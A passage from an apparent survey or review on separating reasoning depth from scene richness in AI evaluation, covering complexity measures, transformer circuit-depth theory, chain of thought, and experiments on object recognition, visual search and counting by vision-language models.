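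A theorem by Ay and colleagues links logical depth to richness. If a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, its logical depth is astronomically large. Below the threshold, the depth can be arbitrarily small, so a moderately rich object doesn't have to be deep.

Another approach sets a time limit in advance. *Kolmogorov's Approach to P vs. NP* (Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2026) defines time-bounded complexity $K^t(y \mid x)$ as the length of the shortest program that turns $x$ into $y$ within $t$ steps. Suppose the limit is long enough to multiply three-digit numbers, or to print 6,000 stored digits, but too short to calculate the 6,000-digit product of two 3,000-digit numbers. $K^t$ is then small for the three-digit problem but jumps to about 20,000 bits for the 3,000-digit problem, because the program has to contain most of the answer. The jump shows that a problem needs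 more steps than the limit allows, but its size reflects the length of the answer, and a different limit would move the jump to a different problem size.

Leonid Levin's version avoids the fixed limit by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Increasing the number of digit products from 9 to 9 million then adds only about 20 bits, so the measure grows slowly. It still allows a program to print a one-word answer.

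Adding up the complexities of a solution's steps would be convenient, but it requires a *chain rule*, under which the complexity of a whole sequence is at least about the sum of the complexities of its parts, each measured with the earlier parts available. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity has such a rule, up to small errors. For time-bounded complexity the rule is only a hypothesis, so a benchmark designer cannot assume it. Kabanets and Kolokolova take up Kolmogorov's suggestion from the late 1960s that disproving this hypothesis could be a way to attack the P versus NP problem.

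*Circuits* solve the problems of loops and printed answers. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, called gates, for inputs of one size. It has no loops, so multiplying longer numbers requires a larger circuit. It also has to be correct for every input of that size, which rules out printing "blue". The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

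A drawback of circuit depth is that it describes a whole class of problems rather than each problem in it. Multiplying 3,000-digit numbers has a single depth, even though multiplying by a one followed by 2,999 zeros is easy. For the arrow task, we can treat each number of hops as a separate class, so that five-hop questions have one depth and fifty-hop questions another. Word problems and proofs are harder to group because nobody has a list of all the problems "of the same form".

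### Operation count, depth and width

We can measure an individual problem if we fix the method used to solve it. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models on multi-step problems, represents the method as a *computation graph*. Each node is a value that the method calculates, and each arrow leads from a value to another that depends on it. The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, and its width describes how many values the solver has to handle in parallel. Both differ from the operation count, which is the total number of elementary steps.

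Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions in any order. A solver who keeps a running total has to do them one after another. A group of people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the eight resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after four rounds.

| Method for adding 16 numbers | Additions | Depth | Most additions in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| In pairs | 15 | 4 | 8 |

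The parity problem has the same structure. A string contains $d$ values, each 1 or −1, and the task is to find the product of $k$ of them; the rest are distractors. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, break the task into $k-1$ products of two values, arranged as a tree of height $\log_2 k$. When $d=16$ and $k=8$, the tree has seven products in three layers. The transformer in their analysis still generates the seven products one at a time, so its chain of thought has seven steps for a problem of depth three.

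Ordinary word problems also contain steps that don't depend on one another. In one of the problems that Samiei and colleagues sorted by number of operations, Tina earns $18 an hour, gets one and a half times that for hours beyond eight in a shift, and works ten hours a day for five days. The dataset's reference solution uses eight operations to reach $990. The longest chain of operations, each dependent on the one before, has five: half the hourly wage, the overtime rate, the overtime pay per day, the overtime pay for five days, and the total.

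A different solution takes six operations in four rounds. In the first round, Tina works 10 − 8 = 2 extra hours a day, each overtime hour is worth 1 + ½ = 1.5 ordinary hours, and one ordinary hour a day for five days earns 18 × 5 = $90. In the second, the extra hours are worth 2 × 1.5 = 3 ordinary hours. In the third, the daily total is 8 + 3 = 11 ordinary hours, and in the fourth, her pay is 11 × 90 = $990. The reference solution overstates the operation count by at least two and the depth by at least one. These errors are small for one problem, but a benchmark that sorts by operation count will put some problems with many operations but little depth in its hardest group.

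Jahangard, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) present *JRDB-Reasoning*, a benchmark of questions about crowded scenes filmed by a robot. They point out that the number of reasoning steps a question takes can't always be determined before someone solves it, so they use a substitute, $D = S + R + T$, where $S$ is the number of people and objects in the question, $R$ is the number of spatial relations between them and $T$ is the number of time slots. Twenty people rated the difficulty of 500 questions, and their ratings agreed strongly with the $D$ scores.

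That agreement supports $D$ as a measure of difficulty, but it doesn't separate depth from operation count. A five-hop arrow question without repeats involves six objects and five relations in one image, so $D = 12$. $D$ is again 12 for a question asking whether five particular objects all point to the star, but a solver can check those five arrows at the same time. $D$ also rises with the number of relevant objects, which is one of the components of richness.

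Strictly speaking, depth is a property of the problem, set by the best possible solution rather than by any particular method. Any worked solution gives an upper limit on depth, but showing that no better one exists requires a proof, and such proofs are rare. The best known solutions also keep improving. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a way to multiply $n$-digit numbers in fewer than about $n \log n$ operations, compared with $n^2$ for the school method.

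For the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, the minimum operation count is now known almost exactly. From the 1960s, the standard algorithm needed about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ numbers. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the minimum number of linear gates, which combine numbers by scaling and adding, is $N (\log N)^{1/2+o(1)}$. Ignoring constants and the vanishing term in the exponent, that is about 4.5 million for a million numbers, compared with about 20 million for the old algorithm. Using the old count as the task's intrinsic complexity would therefore have overstated it by a factor that grows with $N$.

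### Shortcuts through long chains

Some problems need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. In the cup game, a ball lies under one of five cups and someone swaps two cups at a time. The natural way to follow 16 swaps is to update the ball's position after each one, which takes 16 sequential steps. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so a solver who has the whole list of swaps can combine them in pairs. Four rounds of this reduce the 16 swaps to eight rearrangements, then four, then two, then one. One lookup then gives the ball's position.

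The shortcut takes more work in total. Each of its 15 combinations has to record where all five cups go, which makes 75 entries, compared with 16 updates to track a single ball. It works because how the swaps are grouped doesn't affect the result and because a rearrangement of five cups is easy to write down. For a computer with 100 bits of memory, a table of where every possible state leads would have $2^{100}$ entries, so combining steps this way is infeasible.

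Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such shortcuts in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that changes state with each symbol it reads, as the ball changes position with each swap. The paper proves that a transformer can simulate $T$ steps of any automaton with a number of layers that grows only as $\log T$. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow at all. These include the cup game with three or four cups, but not with five, because of the algebra of permutations.

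A learner can also use the same structure during training. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* analyses a method that recursively splits a long sequence of steps into shorter ones, learns to solve those, and joins the results. This method needs far fewer examples than one that learns the long sequences directly.

The arrow task also allows a shortcut, so a question can need fewer sequential steps than it has hops. Suppose a system reads every arrow in the picture at once. One round of lookups gives each object's destination after two arrows, a second round gives the destination after four, and a third after eight. A 16-hop question therefore takes four rounds of lookups after the initial reading, instead of 15. The shortcut saves little on a five-hop question, which takes three rounds instead of four.

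This method has to process every object, including the distractors, so its work grows with the number of objects even when the path stays the same length. With 30 objects, the 16-hop question takes 91 lookups, compared with 15 for following the path. The number of hops equals the reasoning depth only if the solver has to follow one path from the star. Otherwise, going from five hops to eight is not a depth shift, since both take three rounds.

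Other problems seem to have no good shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem *inherently serial* if no network of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the input. Its examples include simulating certain physical systems and some kinds of mathematical reasoning. Some problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial if, as is widely conjectured, not every step-by-step computation can be compressed into a shallow parallel one. The paper argues that machine learning has scaled parallel computation but neglected the serial computation these problems require.

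### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input gives the network more operations per layer but no more layers. The network has to compute any chain of dependent steps within those layers, using a shortcut if necessary.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assume that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is generous compared with the 16-bit numbers common in practice. Under that assumption, a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can simulate the transformer. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and returns 1 if enough of them are 1. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class $TC^0$.

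If $TC^0$ is smaller than the class $NC^1$, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play the five-cup game correctly for sequences of every length, even if it only has to follow one ball.

However, the theorem is about sequences of unlimited length. A network that combined swaps in pairs could handle about a million of them in 20 rounds, and large language models have dozens of layers. If a model loses track of the ball after 30 swaps, the theorem's limit on computation is unlikely to be the reason. The model more likely failed to learn this shortcut.

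Threshold circuits can add any number of numbers, and so multiply two numbers of any length, in constant depth. By that standard, going from three-digit to 3,000-digit numbers greatly increases the number of operations but leaves the depth about the same. The school method of long multiplication, however, has a deep computation graph because it passes carries from column to column. Dziri and colleagues based their computation graph on this method when they used multi-digit multiplication as one of their multi-step tasks.

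A chain of thought gives the network additional serial steps. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so 16 tokens allow 16 passes in sequence. In the cup game, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the gain depends on the number of written steps. A transformer gains little if the number of steps grows as the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the cup game with any fixed number of cups. If it grows polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. The proofs again assume logarithmic precision, along with an idealised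 form of attention that spreads evenly over the highest-scoring positions and a slightly modified normalisation of the network's values.

Yin and colleagues cite a related result by Li and colleagues, who worked with constant precision, and write that the two papers together show that a transformer with polynomially many steps can compute anything in P/poly. This class allows a different circuit for each input length, so the transformer can have different weights for each length. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about depth shifts, where a model has to solve longer problems than it trained on with the weights it already has.

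Repeating layers is another way to add serial steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal analysed transformers that run the same block of layers about $\log n$ times for an input of length $n$. These can simulate any finite automaton and determine whether two points in a graph are connected, which fixed-depth transformers cannot do if standard conjectures hold. Unlike a chain of thought, repeated layers don't require the model to express each intermediate result as a single token, and they can update every position at once, which suits the pairing method for the cup game.

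More tokens or more passes don't always add useful serial computation. Yin and colleagues mention experiments in which transformers solved problems using meaningless filler tokens. Because the filler is fixed in advance, the network can process all of it in parallel, so it adds width but not depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also has a theorem about diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually removing noise. If the network inside a diffusion model has a fixed depth and computes its denoising function accurately, even an unlimited number of denoising steps can't take the model beyond $TC^0$.

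### Being able to compute a solution and being able to learn it

All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Parity is easy to compute, but Yin and colleagues note that when every input is equally likely and $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, no finite-precision gradient-based method can learn it in polynomial time from inputs and answers alone. The difficulty is finding out which values matter. Kim and Suzuki show theoretically that intermediate steps remove this difficulty for transformers.

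*Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (2023) reviews a broader theorem that a neural network can efficiently learn any function computable in polynomial time if the training data includes enough intermediate steps. Some of these functions cannot be learned in polynomial time from inputs and answers alone. The paper also describes *length complexity*, the number of intermediate tokens a model needs to learn a function. This may be higher than the number needed to compute the function, because a step can help the model learn even if the computation doesn't need it.

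More intermediate steps are not always better. Yin and colleagues analyzed theoretically how a one-layer transformer learns parity problems in which the relevant values are sometimes all equal. Equal values make the relevant positions easier to spot, and without a chain of thought the network learned the task after a single update of its weights. Training with a chain of thought got worse as such examples became more common, and it failed when they made up the whole training set. If all the relevant values are equal, the product of any two is 1, so the worked steps don't show which two belong together. The result holds for one way of dividing up parity, with training on correct intermediate values at every step, and it may not extend to other tasks.

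In the same analysis, training on longer solutions also requires that a smaller share of them contain errors in the worked steps. The share of corrupted chains that training can tolerate shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, so going from 8 relevant values to 80 would cut it by a factor of about ten.

### Primitives, prior knowledge and tools

Every count of steps depends on what a solver can do in one step. For someone who knows that 47 × 89 = 4,183, the problem has a depth of one. A solver who works from single-digit products needs four of them, which can be done in parallel, and then three additions in two rounds (63 + 560 and 360 + 3,200, followed by 623 + 3,560). If adding two digits is also a separate step, the carries make the chain longer. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies the granularity of the worked steps in training.

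Changing the list of primitive operations moderately is less likely to affect an experiment's conclusion when the gap in depth between training and test is large. Suppose any operation in one list takes at most three dependent operations from another, and vice versa. Training problems of depth 3 under the first list then have a depth of at most 9 under the second, and test problems of depth 30 have a depth of at least 10, so the test is still a depth shift. If the test problems had a depth of only 6 under the first list, their depths might overlap with those of the training problems under the second.

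The argument fails for primitives that can replace a chain of any length. Threshold gates do this for addition, and a calculator does it for multiplication. For a model with a calculator, multiplying two 3,000-digit numbers is a single step, although the model has to copy 6,000 digits correctly to use it.

Prior knowledge has a similar effect on the search for a solution, but step counts usually leave that search out. A three-line proof has few steps, but finding it may take years. If a solver tries candidate programs from the shortest upwards, each bit of information it already has about the right one can roughly halve the search, so ten bits can make it about a thousand times faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that the complexity of the process that produced the training data limits this speed-up. If the process is simple, the speed-up never exceeds a constant factor,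 however many examples the solver sees. In the arrow task, a solver that knows the rule has nothing to search for, so the task is a cleaner test of depth than theorem proving.

A tool that runs code changes the arrow task most. The model can list where each arrow points, write a loop that follows them, and give the number of hops to the program. Going from five hops to 5,000 changes one number in the code, while going from 3 objects to 30 requires reading and copying 27 more arrows, so an experiment meant to test depth would mostly test perception. $K(y \mid x)$ is also a more sensible measure for a model with such a tool than for one that has to carry out every step itself, because the model with the tool only has to write the program.

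## Recognising objects as scenes become richer

People usually recognise objects at a glance, but Samiei and colleagues claim that the task requires reasoning when a scene is rich enough. A network trained on a few well-separated objects learns to match patterns of pixels to labels. They argue that its fixed path of computation can't handle dozens of overlapping objects, so the system has to divide the picture into objects, work out how they relate, and combine their features systematically. They don't test this with an experiment. If they are right, a network with a fixed number of steps should do worse as scenes contain more objects. A system that can take more steps should do better, and it should use more of them on richer scenes.

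### Extra layers and feedback connections

Some early evidence comes from *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020), which compared 40 people with seven convolutional image classifiers that had between 6 and 152 layers. The researchers cut objects from 27 categories out of photographs and put each one on a white background, in a scene where it belonged, or in a scene where it did not. The people saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask (a second image that interrupts the brain's processing of the first), and then chose one of the 27 category names.

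People were most accurate on white backgrounds and least accurate when the object did not belong in the scene. Every network also did worse with an unsuitable scene than with a suitable one, though the gap shrank as depth increased. The six-layer network did better with a suitable scene than with plain white, so it was partly recognising the scene. Adding noise to the unsuitable backgrounds raised accuracy, which confirms that they had been interfering with recognition.

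In a second experiment, the researchers trained four of the networks on smaller images, with the objects either cut out or left in their scenes. All four learned faster at first from the cut-out objects. The six-layer network kept this advantage throughout training, but in the deeper networks it soon disappeared.

Seijdel and colleagues conclude that a deep enough network separates an object from its background without any special mechanism. This is a problem for the idea that segmentation is a hallmark of reasoning, because the network did it with a fixed stack of layers. Extra sequential steps did help, however. A network with recurrent connections, which let it reuse the same layers, also performed like a very deep one. But it differed in depth and size from the feedforward network it was compared with, so recurrence may not fully explain its performance.

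This experiment provides little evidence about richness. Suitable and unsuitable scenes are about equally rich, so the performance gap between them comes from a change in correlations: it depends on which objects and scenes appeared together in the training photographs. The white backgrounds were less rich than ordinary photographs, and no picture had a second object to name.

In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017) varied the number of objects. In one task, their networks had to name all the digits in a picture of three, four or five overlapping digits. In another, they had to name one digit under 10, 30 or 50 fragments of other digits. The feedforward networks had two hidden layers and processed each picture once. The recurrent networks also had connections within layers, connections from the higher layer back to the lower one, or both, and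 ran for four time steps.

The recurrent networks outperformed feedforward networks with roughly as many parameters at every level of clutter. They also did better with no clutter, and with random noise, where the researchers had expected no benefit. Recurrence therefore seems to help recognition in general rather than only in crowded scenes. However, the controls matched the number of parameters but not the number of sequential steps, so a deeper feedforward network might have closed the gap.

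The recurrent networks also took four steps whether a picture had three digits or five, so computation did not grow with the scene. Each level of clutter had its own training set of 100,000 images. A network tested on five digits had therefore trained on five digits, so testing on richer scenes involved no richness shift.

People also seem to need extra processing when something hides part of an object. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, recorded the magnetic fields of 15 people's brains while they looked at pictures of objects. A classifier identified an object from these signals most accurately 139 milliseconds after it appeared if it was fully visible, and 199 milliseconds after it appeared if 60% of it was covered. Showing a mask after the picture impaired recognition only of covered objects. AlexNet, a feedforward network, matched people on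 fully visible objects but did worse than them on covered ones, while a recurrent network matched them on both.

Rajaei and colleagues attribute the delay to recurrent processing. Whether such processing counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition, but 60 milliseconds is far too short for the slow, deliberate thought usually called "System 2".

### Why a single vector can confuse several objects

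Scenes with several objects create a problem that a single covered object does not. A network might have one unit for each of the features red, green, square and circle. A red square next to a green circle switches on all four units, but so does a green square next to a red circle, so later layers cannot distinguish the two pictures. Keeping each object's features together is known as the *binding problem*, and Samiei and colleagues call the failure to do this the *superposition catastrophe*.

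Using a separate unit for every combination of features would prevent the confusion. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) calls this a conjunctive code, and calls the version with shared units a compositional code. For the rendered objects in CLEVR, a compositional code needs 3 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 15 units, one for each shape, size, material and colour. A conjunctive code needs 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 units, or 960,000 if it must also distinguish 10,000 positions.

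The compositional code also generalises better, since whatever a network learns about red triangles through its unit for red carries over to other red things. But when several objects use the same units at once, they can interfere with each other. People reduce this by attending to objects one at a time. When they can't, for example because they have to answer quickly, they sometimes report *illusory conjunctions*, such as a red square in a picture of a green square and a red circle.

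Real networks are less fragile than the four-unit example. Their early layers preserve each feature's location, and a vector of several hundred numbers can hold information about more than one object. But the vector's length is fixed, so each added object leaves less room for the others.

### Slots, and tests with more objects than in training

*Slots* give each object a vector of its own. The best-known method is Slot Attention, which *FORLA* (2025) describes in outline. It turns the picture into $N$ feature vectors, roughly one for each small region, and fills $K$ slots with starting values, which can be random. It then assigns regions to slots over several rounds. In each round, the model calculates a score $a_{ik}$ for how well region $i$ matches slot $k$, and converts the scores into weights:

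$$W_{ik} = \frac{e^{a_{ik}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{a_{il}}}$$

Each region's weights add up to 1, so a region that matches one slot well contributes little to the others. With two slots and scores of 3 and 1, for example, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The model then updates each slot using the regions with the most weight in it. Training usually requires the model to reconstruct the picture from the slots, so nobody has to label the objects.

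The slots are interchangeable, so a user can add more for a richer scene without retraining the model. Real photographs are harder than rendered scenes because reconstructing their pixels does not reliably produce slots that separate the objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) notes that later slot models build on large pretrained vision networks, and *FORLA* adds that these models reconstruct such a network's features instead of the pixels.

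Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested a true richness shift in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained 250 models, each on one of five datasets of computer-generated scenes. Of these, 200 were object-centric, meaning that they represented objects separately. These came from four designs, each trained on every dataset from ten random starting points. The other 50 were variational autoencoders, which compress the whole picture into one vector. The researchers then tested the models trained on CLEVR, one of the five datasets, on pictures with more objects than any in training.

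The adjusted Rand index was used to measure how well the object-centric models grouped pixels into objects. It is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. Covering part of the picture with a grey square generally lowered the index only slightly, and adding objects lowered it by about as much. Cropping the picture often lowered it much more.

The models were less successful at representing the objects' properties. The researchers trained a small network on 10,000 pictures to read properties such as colour, shape and position from the slots, and tested it on 2,000 others. It generally did worse, and often much worse, after changes to the whole scene. Retraining it on the changed scenes reversed only a little of the drop in performance, so the slots must have become less accurate. These results pool the added objects with the grey squares and the cropping, so they don't isolate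 the effect of a richer scene.

Dittadi and colleagues found that variational autoencoders, which represent a scene as a fixed-length vector, generalised fairly well to unfamiliar numbers of objects, though not nearly as well as some of the object-centric models. Adding objects increased the autoencoders' reconstruction error more than that of the object-centric models.

The designs in this study also differ in how they handle additional objects. Slot Attention updates all its slots in parallel, so a richer scene needs more slots but not necessarily more rounds of updates. Two of the other designs, MONet and GENESIS, compute their slots one after another, so more slots require more sequential steps. A system can therefore represent more objects through either a longer chain of computation or more parallel capacity, and in that respect the claim that a rich scene forces a system to reason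 is too strong.

### Search and counting in earlier vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Campbell and colleagues tested four that were current in 2024: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They took their tasks from research on human vision. In *visual search*, a model had to report whether a target was present among 4 to 50 distractors.

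A green circle among red circles has a unique colour, and every model had perfect accuracy on these displays, regardless of the number of distractors. A green L among red Ls and green Ts is harder to find because it shares its shape with some distractors and its colour with the others. Accuracy on these displays was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. The results for three-dimensional spheres and cubes followed the same pattern.

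The models also had to count between 1 and 20 objects. They were very accurate with up to five, but accuracy dropped sharply from six onwards. They did best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

Neither of the usual measures of richness, number of objects and description length, predicts all of these results. A display of fifty objects could be easy or hard to search, so the number of objects alone does not predict accuracy. Description length does predict the search result, because when distractors come in two equally common kinds, specifying the kind of each one takes an extra bit. But it predicts the opposite of the counting result, since identical objects have the shortest description and the models counted them worst. If an experiment measured richness by description length, accuracy at counting a fixed number of objects would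 appear to improve as scenes became richer.

Campbell and colleagues attribute both results to interference. Objects that differ rely less on the same units, so the network is less likely to confuse them. To test this, they asked models to describe scenes and counted the *feature triplets* in each one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because two share a colour and two share a shape, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. Models made more errors in scenes with more triplets and in scenes with more objects.

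The counting result has another possible explanation. The prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, and it is much easier to lose one's place in a list that repeats "red circle" fifteen times than in one where every entry is different. Part of the difficulty with identical objects could therefore come from writing the list rather than from seeing the objects.

The same researchers also showed models three pairs of objects, either together in one picture or in three separate pictures. GPT-4v correctly reported all the objects' features in 85% of the single pictures and 100% of the separate ones. The objects were the same in both conditions, so the difficulty came from having them all in one picture.

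Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, obtained a similar benefit by drawing three horizontal lines across each picture and telling the model to scan it in order. On flat displays of 20 to 50 objects, GPT-4o's average search score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 out of 1. The score combines accuracy when the target is present and when it is absent. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting 10 to 20 flat shapes rose from 12% to 39%. Mahdieh Soleymani Baghshah co-wrote both this paper and the one by Samiei and colleagues.

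The gains were uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting flat shapes rose only from 8.5% to 10.7%, and on photographs one open model counted slightly worse with the lines. Izadi and colleagues found that instructions alone were not enough. They attribute the improvement to sequential processing, but the lines also divide a crowded picture into four less crowded strips, which could reduce interference even if the model processes them in parallel. Accuracy usually improved even though adding lines makes the picture richer by any count of its contents.

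### Search by newer models

By 2026, the best models had largely stopped failing at this sort of search. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) used displays of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. In the easy condition, the target was a red T among black Ts, and every model found it every time. In the hard condition, the red T was among red Ls and black Ts.

Wick also counted *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text that a model generates before its answer. A model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so the token count served as a measure of effort. The table gives the results for the hard condition. The last column shows the average number of tokens added by each extra letter when the target was present.

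| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters | Extra tokens per letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | No separate reasoning |
| o4-mini | 54% | No clear increase |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% | No separate reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 5.0 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the hard condition, GPT-5.5 used about 140 more tokens with 32 letters than with 4. In the easy condition, the number of tokens barely changed with the number of letters. People's reaction times show the same contrast, staying flat when a target has a unique feature and rising with the number of items when it doesn't.

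Small letters are harder to read in a crowded display, so the additional tokens might reflect poor visibility rather than search. To check this, Wick blurred displays of 16 and 32 letters without changing their layout. Mild blur did not increase GPT-5.5's token use, but extreme blur did. Legibility therefore explains little of the increase in tokens on crowded displays, at least for this model.

These results support part of the claim about rich scenes, because GPT-5.5 does more work as the number of letters grows. But the reasoning depth required hardly changes, since checking whether one letter is a red T does not depend on the result for any other letter. A system could check all 32 at once and then combine the answers in a few rounds.

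Long reasoning isn't necessary for every crowded display. In another task, the target was a black T among black Ls, so colour could not help. When there was no T, GPT-5.5's average rose from about 80 tokens with four letters to 422 with 32. Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens at every display size and made no mistakes. That left almost no room to work through the letters in writing, so nearly all of the search must have happened within its fixed layers.

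Those layers failed on a task that seems simpler. The displays contained 4 to 32 short bars, and the question was whether one was tilted. When all the bars were vertical, Claude answered correctly in only 51 of 100 cases, often reporting a tilted bar that wasn't there. In the reverse task, which asked whether there was a vertical bar among tilted ones, Claude answered correctly in 96 of the 100 cases where there was none. GPT-5.5 made no errors on either task, but typically used 241 tokens on the first and 69 on the second.

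A display of identical vertical bars is as rich as one of identical tilted bars, so richness cannot explain the difference. The wording of the question might explain it, because the question was about a tilted bar in one prompt and a vertical bar in the other.

The results for the tilted bars also show why token counts need to be reported alongside accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in a mode where it controls how much it reasons, so a low count could mean that the task was easy or that the model stopped too soon. Training also affects how much a model writes, so if one model uses five tokens per letter and another uses one, that doesn't mean the task is five times as hard for the first. Wick couldn't rule out that models write more about busier pictures, although the flat counts in the easy condition are evidence against that as a general explanation.

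The token counts also differ from human reaction times in some respects. People take longer per item when the target is absent than when it is present, about 2.8 times as long in the data that Wick used. In the red T task, GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, adding 5.0 tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. With black letters, it followed the human pattern, adding 3.8 tokens per letter when the target was present and 12.5 when it was absent. The reversal that Wick emphasises may therefore be specific to one kind of display.

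### Counting by newer models

Counting is still difficult for many models. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pictures of dots and on photographs. It estimated the largest number of dots up to which each model gave the exact count at least 80% of the time. This limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20 and 50 to 200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

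Photographs were much harder than dots. The table gives the percentage of exact answers by the number of objects to count.

| Objects in photograph | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| 16–25 | 70% | 75% | 30% |
| 26–40 | 48% | 40% | 20% |
| 41–60 | 33% | 45% | 5% |
| 61–80 | 23% | 20% | 5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash could count 100 dots but usually miscounted 70 objects in a photograph. Objects in photographs overlap and vary in size, and many were tiny because the original photographs were only 384 pixels high. The same number of objects is therefore not equally difficult to count in both sets of pictures, so a threshold from one does not apply to the other.

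The models could reason before answering, and some reasoned more when a picture had more dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 reasoning tokens over all the pictures, 1,720 when there were at least 40 dots, and 3,146 when there were 150. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used about 120 however many dots there were. Grok 4.20 used the most, with a median of 4,288 for 40 or more dots, although its reliable range was the shortest.

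Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more informative. Turning reasoning off reduced GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 9 percentage points and its reliable range from seven dots to two. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy hardly changed, though its reliable range fell from seven dots to four. Gemini 3.7 Flash still used about 500 tokens at its lowest setting, so we can't tell from its results how well it would count without reasoning.

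Jia and colleagues also tested whether counting objects one at a time would help, by giving the models a tool that draws numbered marks on the picture. On pictures with at least five dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 29% without marks to 54% when it could place many at once, and to 52% when it had to place them one by one. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell from 100% without marks to 94% with marks in batches and 85% with single marks. The tool did not help most of the nine models.

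These results count against the idea that models fail in rich scenes mainly because they don't examine objects in sequence. Working in sequence helps only if each step is accurate, and several models placed their marks too far from the objects. In photographs, the models that could point accurately mostly erred by skipping objects and seldom counted one twice.

Explicit tallying worked when a model kept to it. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to write out its reasoning for pictures of 80 or more dots, it tallied the dots row by row in six of 30 answers, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it added up estimates for each region, and only eight were exact. The model may have tallied row by row only for the neatest arrangements, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

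Dots in a nearly regular grid have a shorter description than scattered ones, but they are not always easier to count. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered directly, it gave the right total for about 51% of the nearly regular arrays, 58% of the random ones and 67% of the clustered ones. With the marking tool, the order reversed, and it was right on 90%, 79% and 71%. A grid evidently helps a model that works through the dots but not one that estimates the total, so the same difference in richness can make a task easier or harder depending on the method.

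It is unclear whether newer models still find identical objects harder to count than varied ones. Jia and colleagues included pictures of mixed shapes and colours, but these had at least eight objects, while many of the plain pictures had only one to four. Some models did better on the mixed pictures and others on the plain ones, but the difference in the number of objects makes either result hard to interpret.

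### Richer scenes with unknown training data

None of these tests of vision-language models is confirmed to involve a richness shift, because the companies that make the leading models do not publish their training pictures. Those pictures probably include crowds, full bookshelves and pages of text, so a display of 32 letters may be well within their range. Falling accuracy doesn't confirm a shift either, since crowded scenes can be difficult even for a model that has trained on many of them.

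The same uncertainty affects the improvement since 2024. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may handle richer scenes because they generalise better, because they reason before answering, or because their training included similar displays. Psychologists have published search displays with coloured letters for decades, and a developer can generate millions more with a short program. High accuracy with 32 letters shows that a model can do the task, but not that it can generalise beyond its training data.

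Researchers can get around this problem by training small networks themselves. For example, they could use Spoerer and colleagues' digit generator to train one network on pictures of three digits and another on pictures of five, then test both on new pictures of five. The second network's errors would show how hard five digits are to recognise after suitable training, and any additional errors by the first would be due to the richness shift.

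## Solving problems as solutions need more steps

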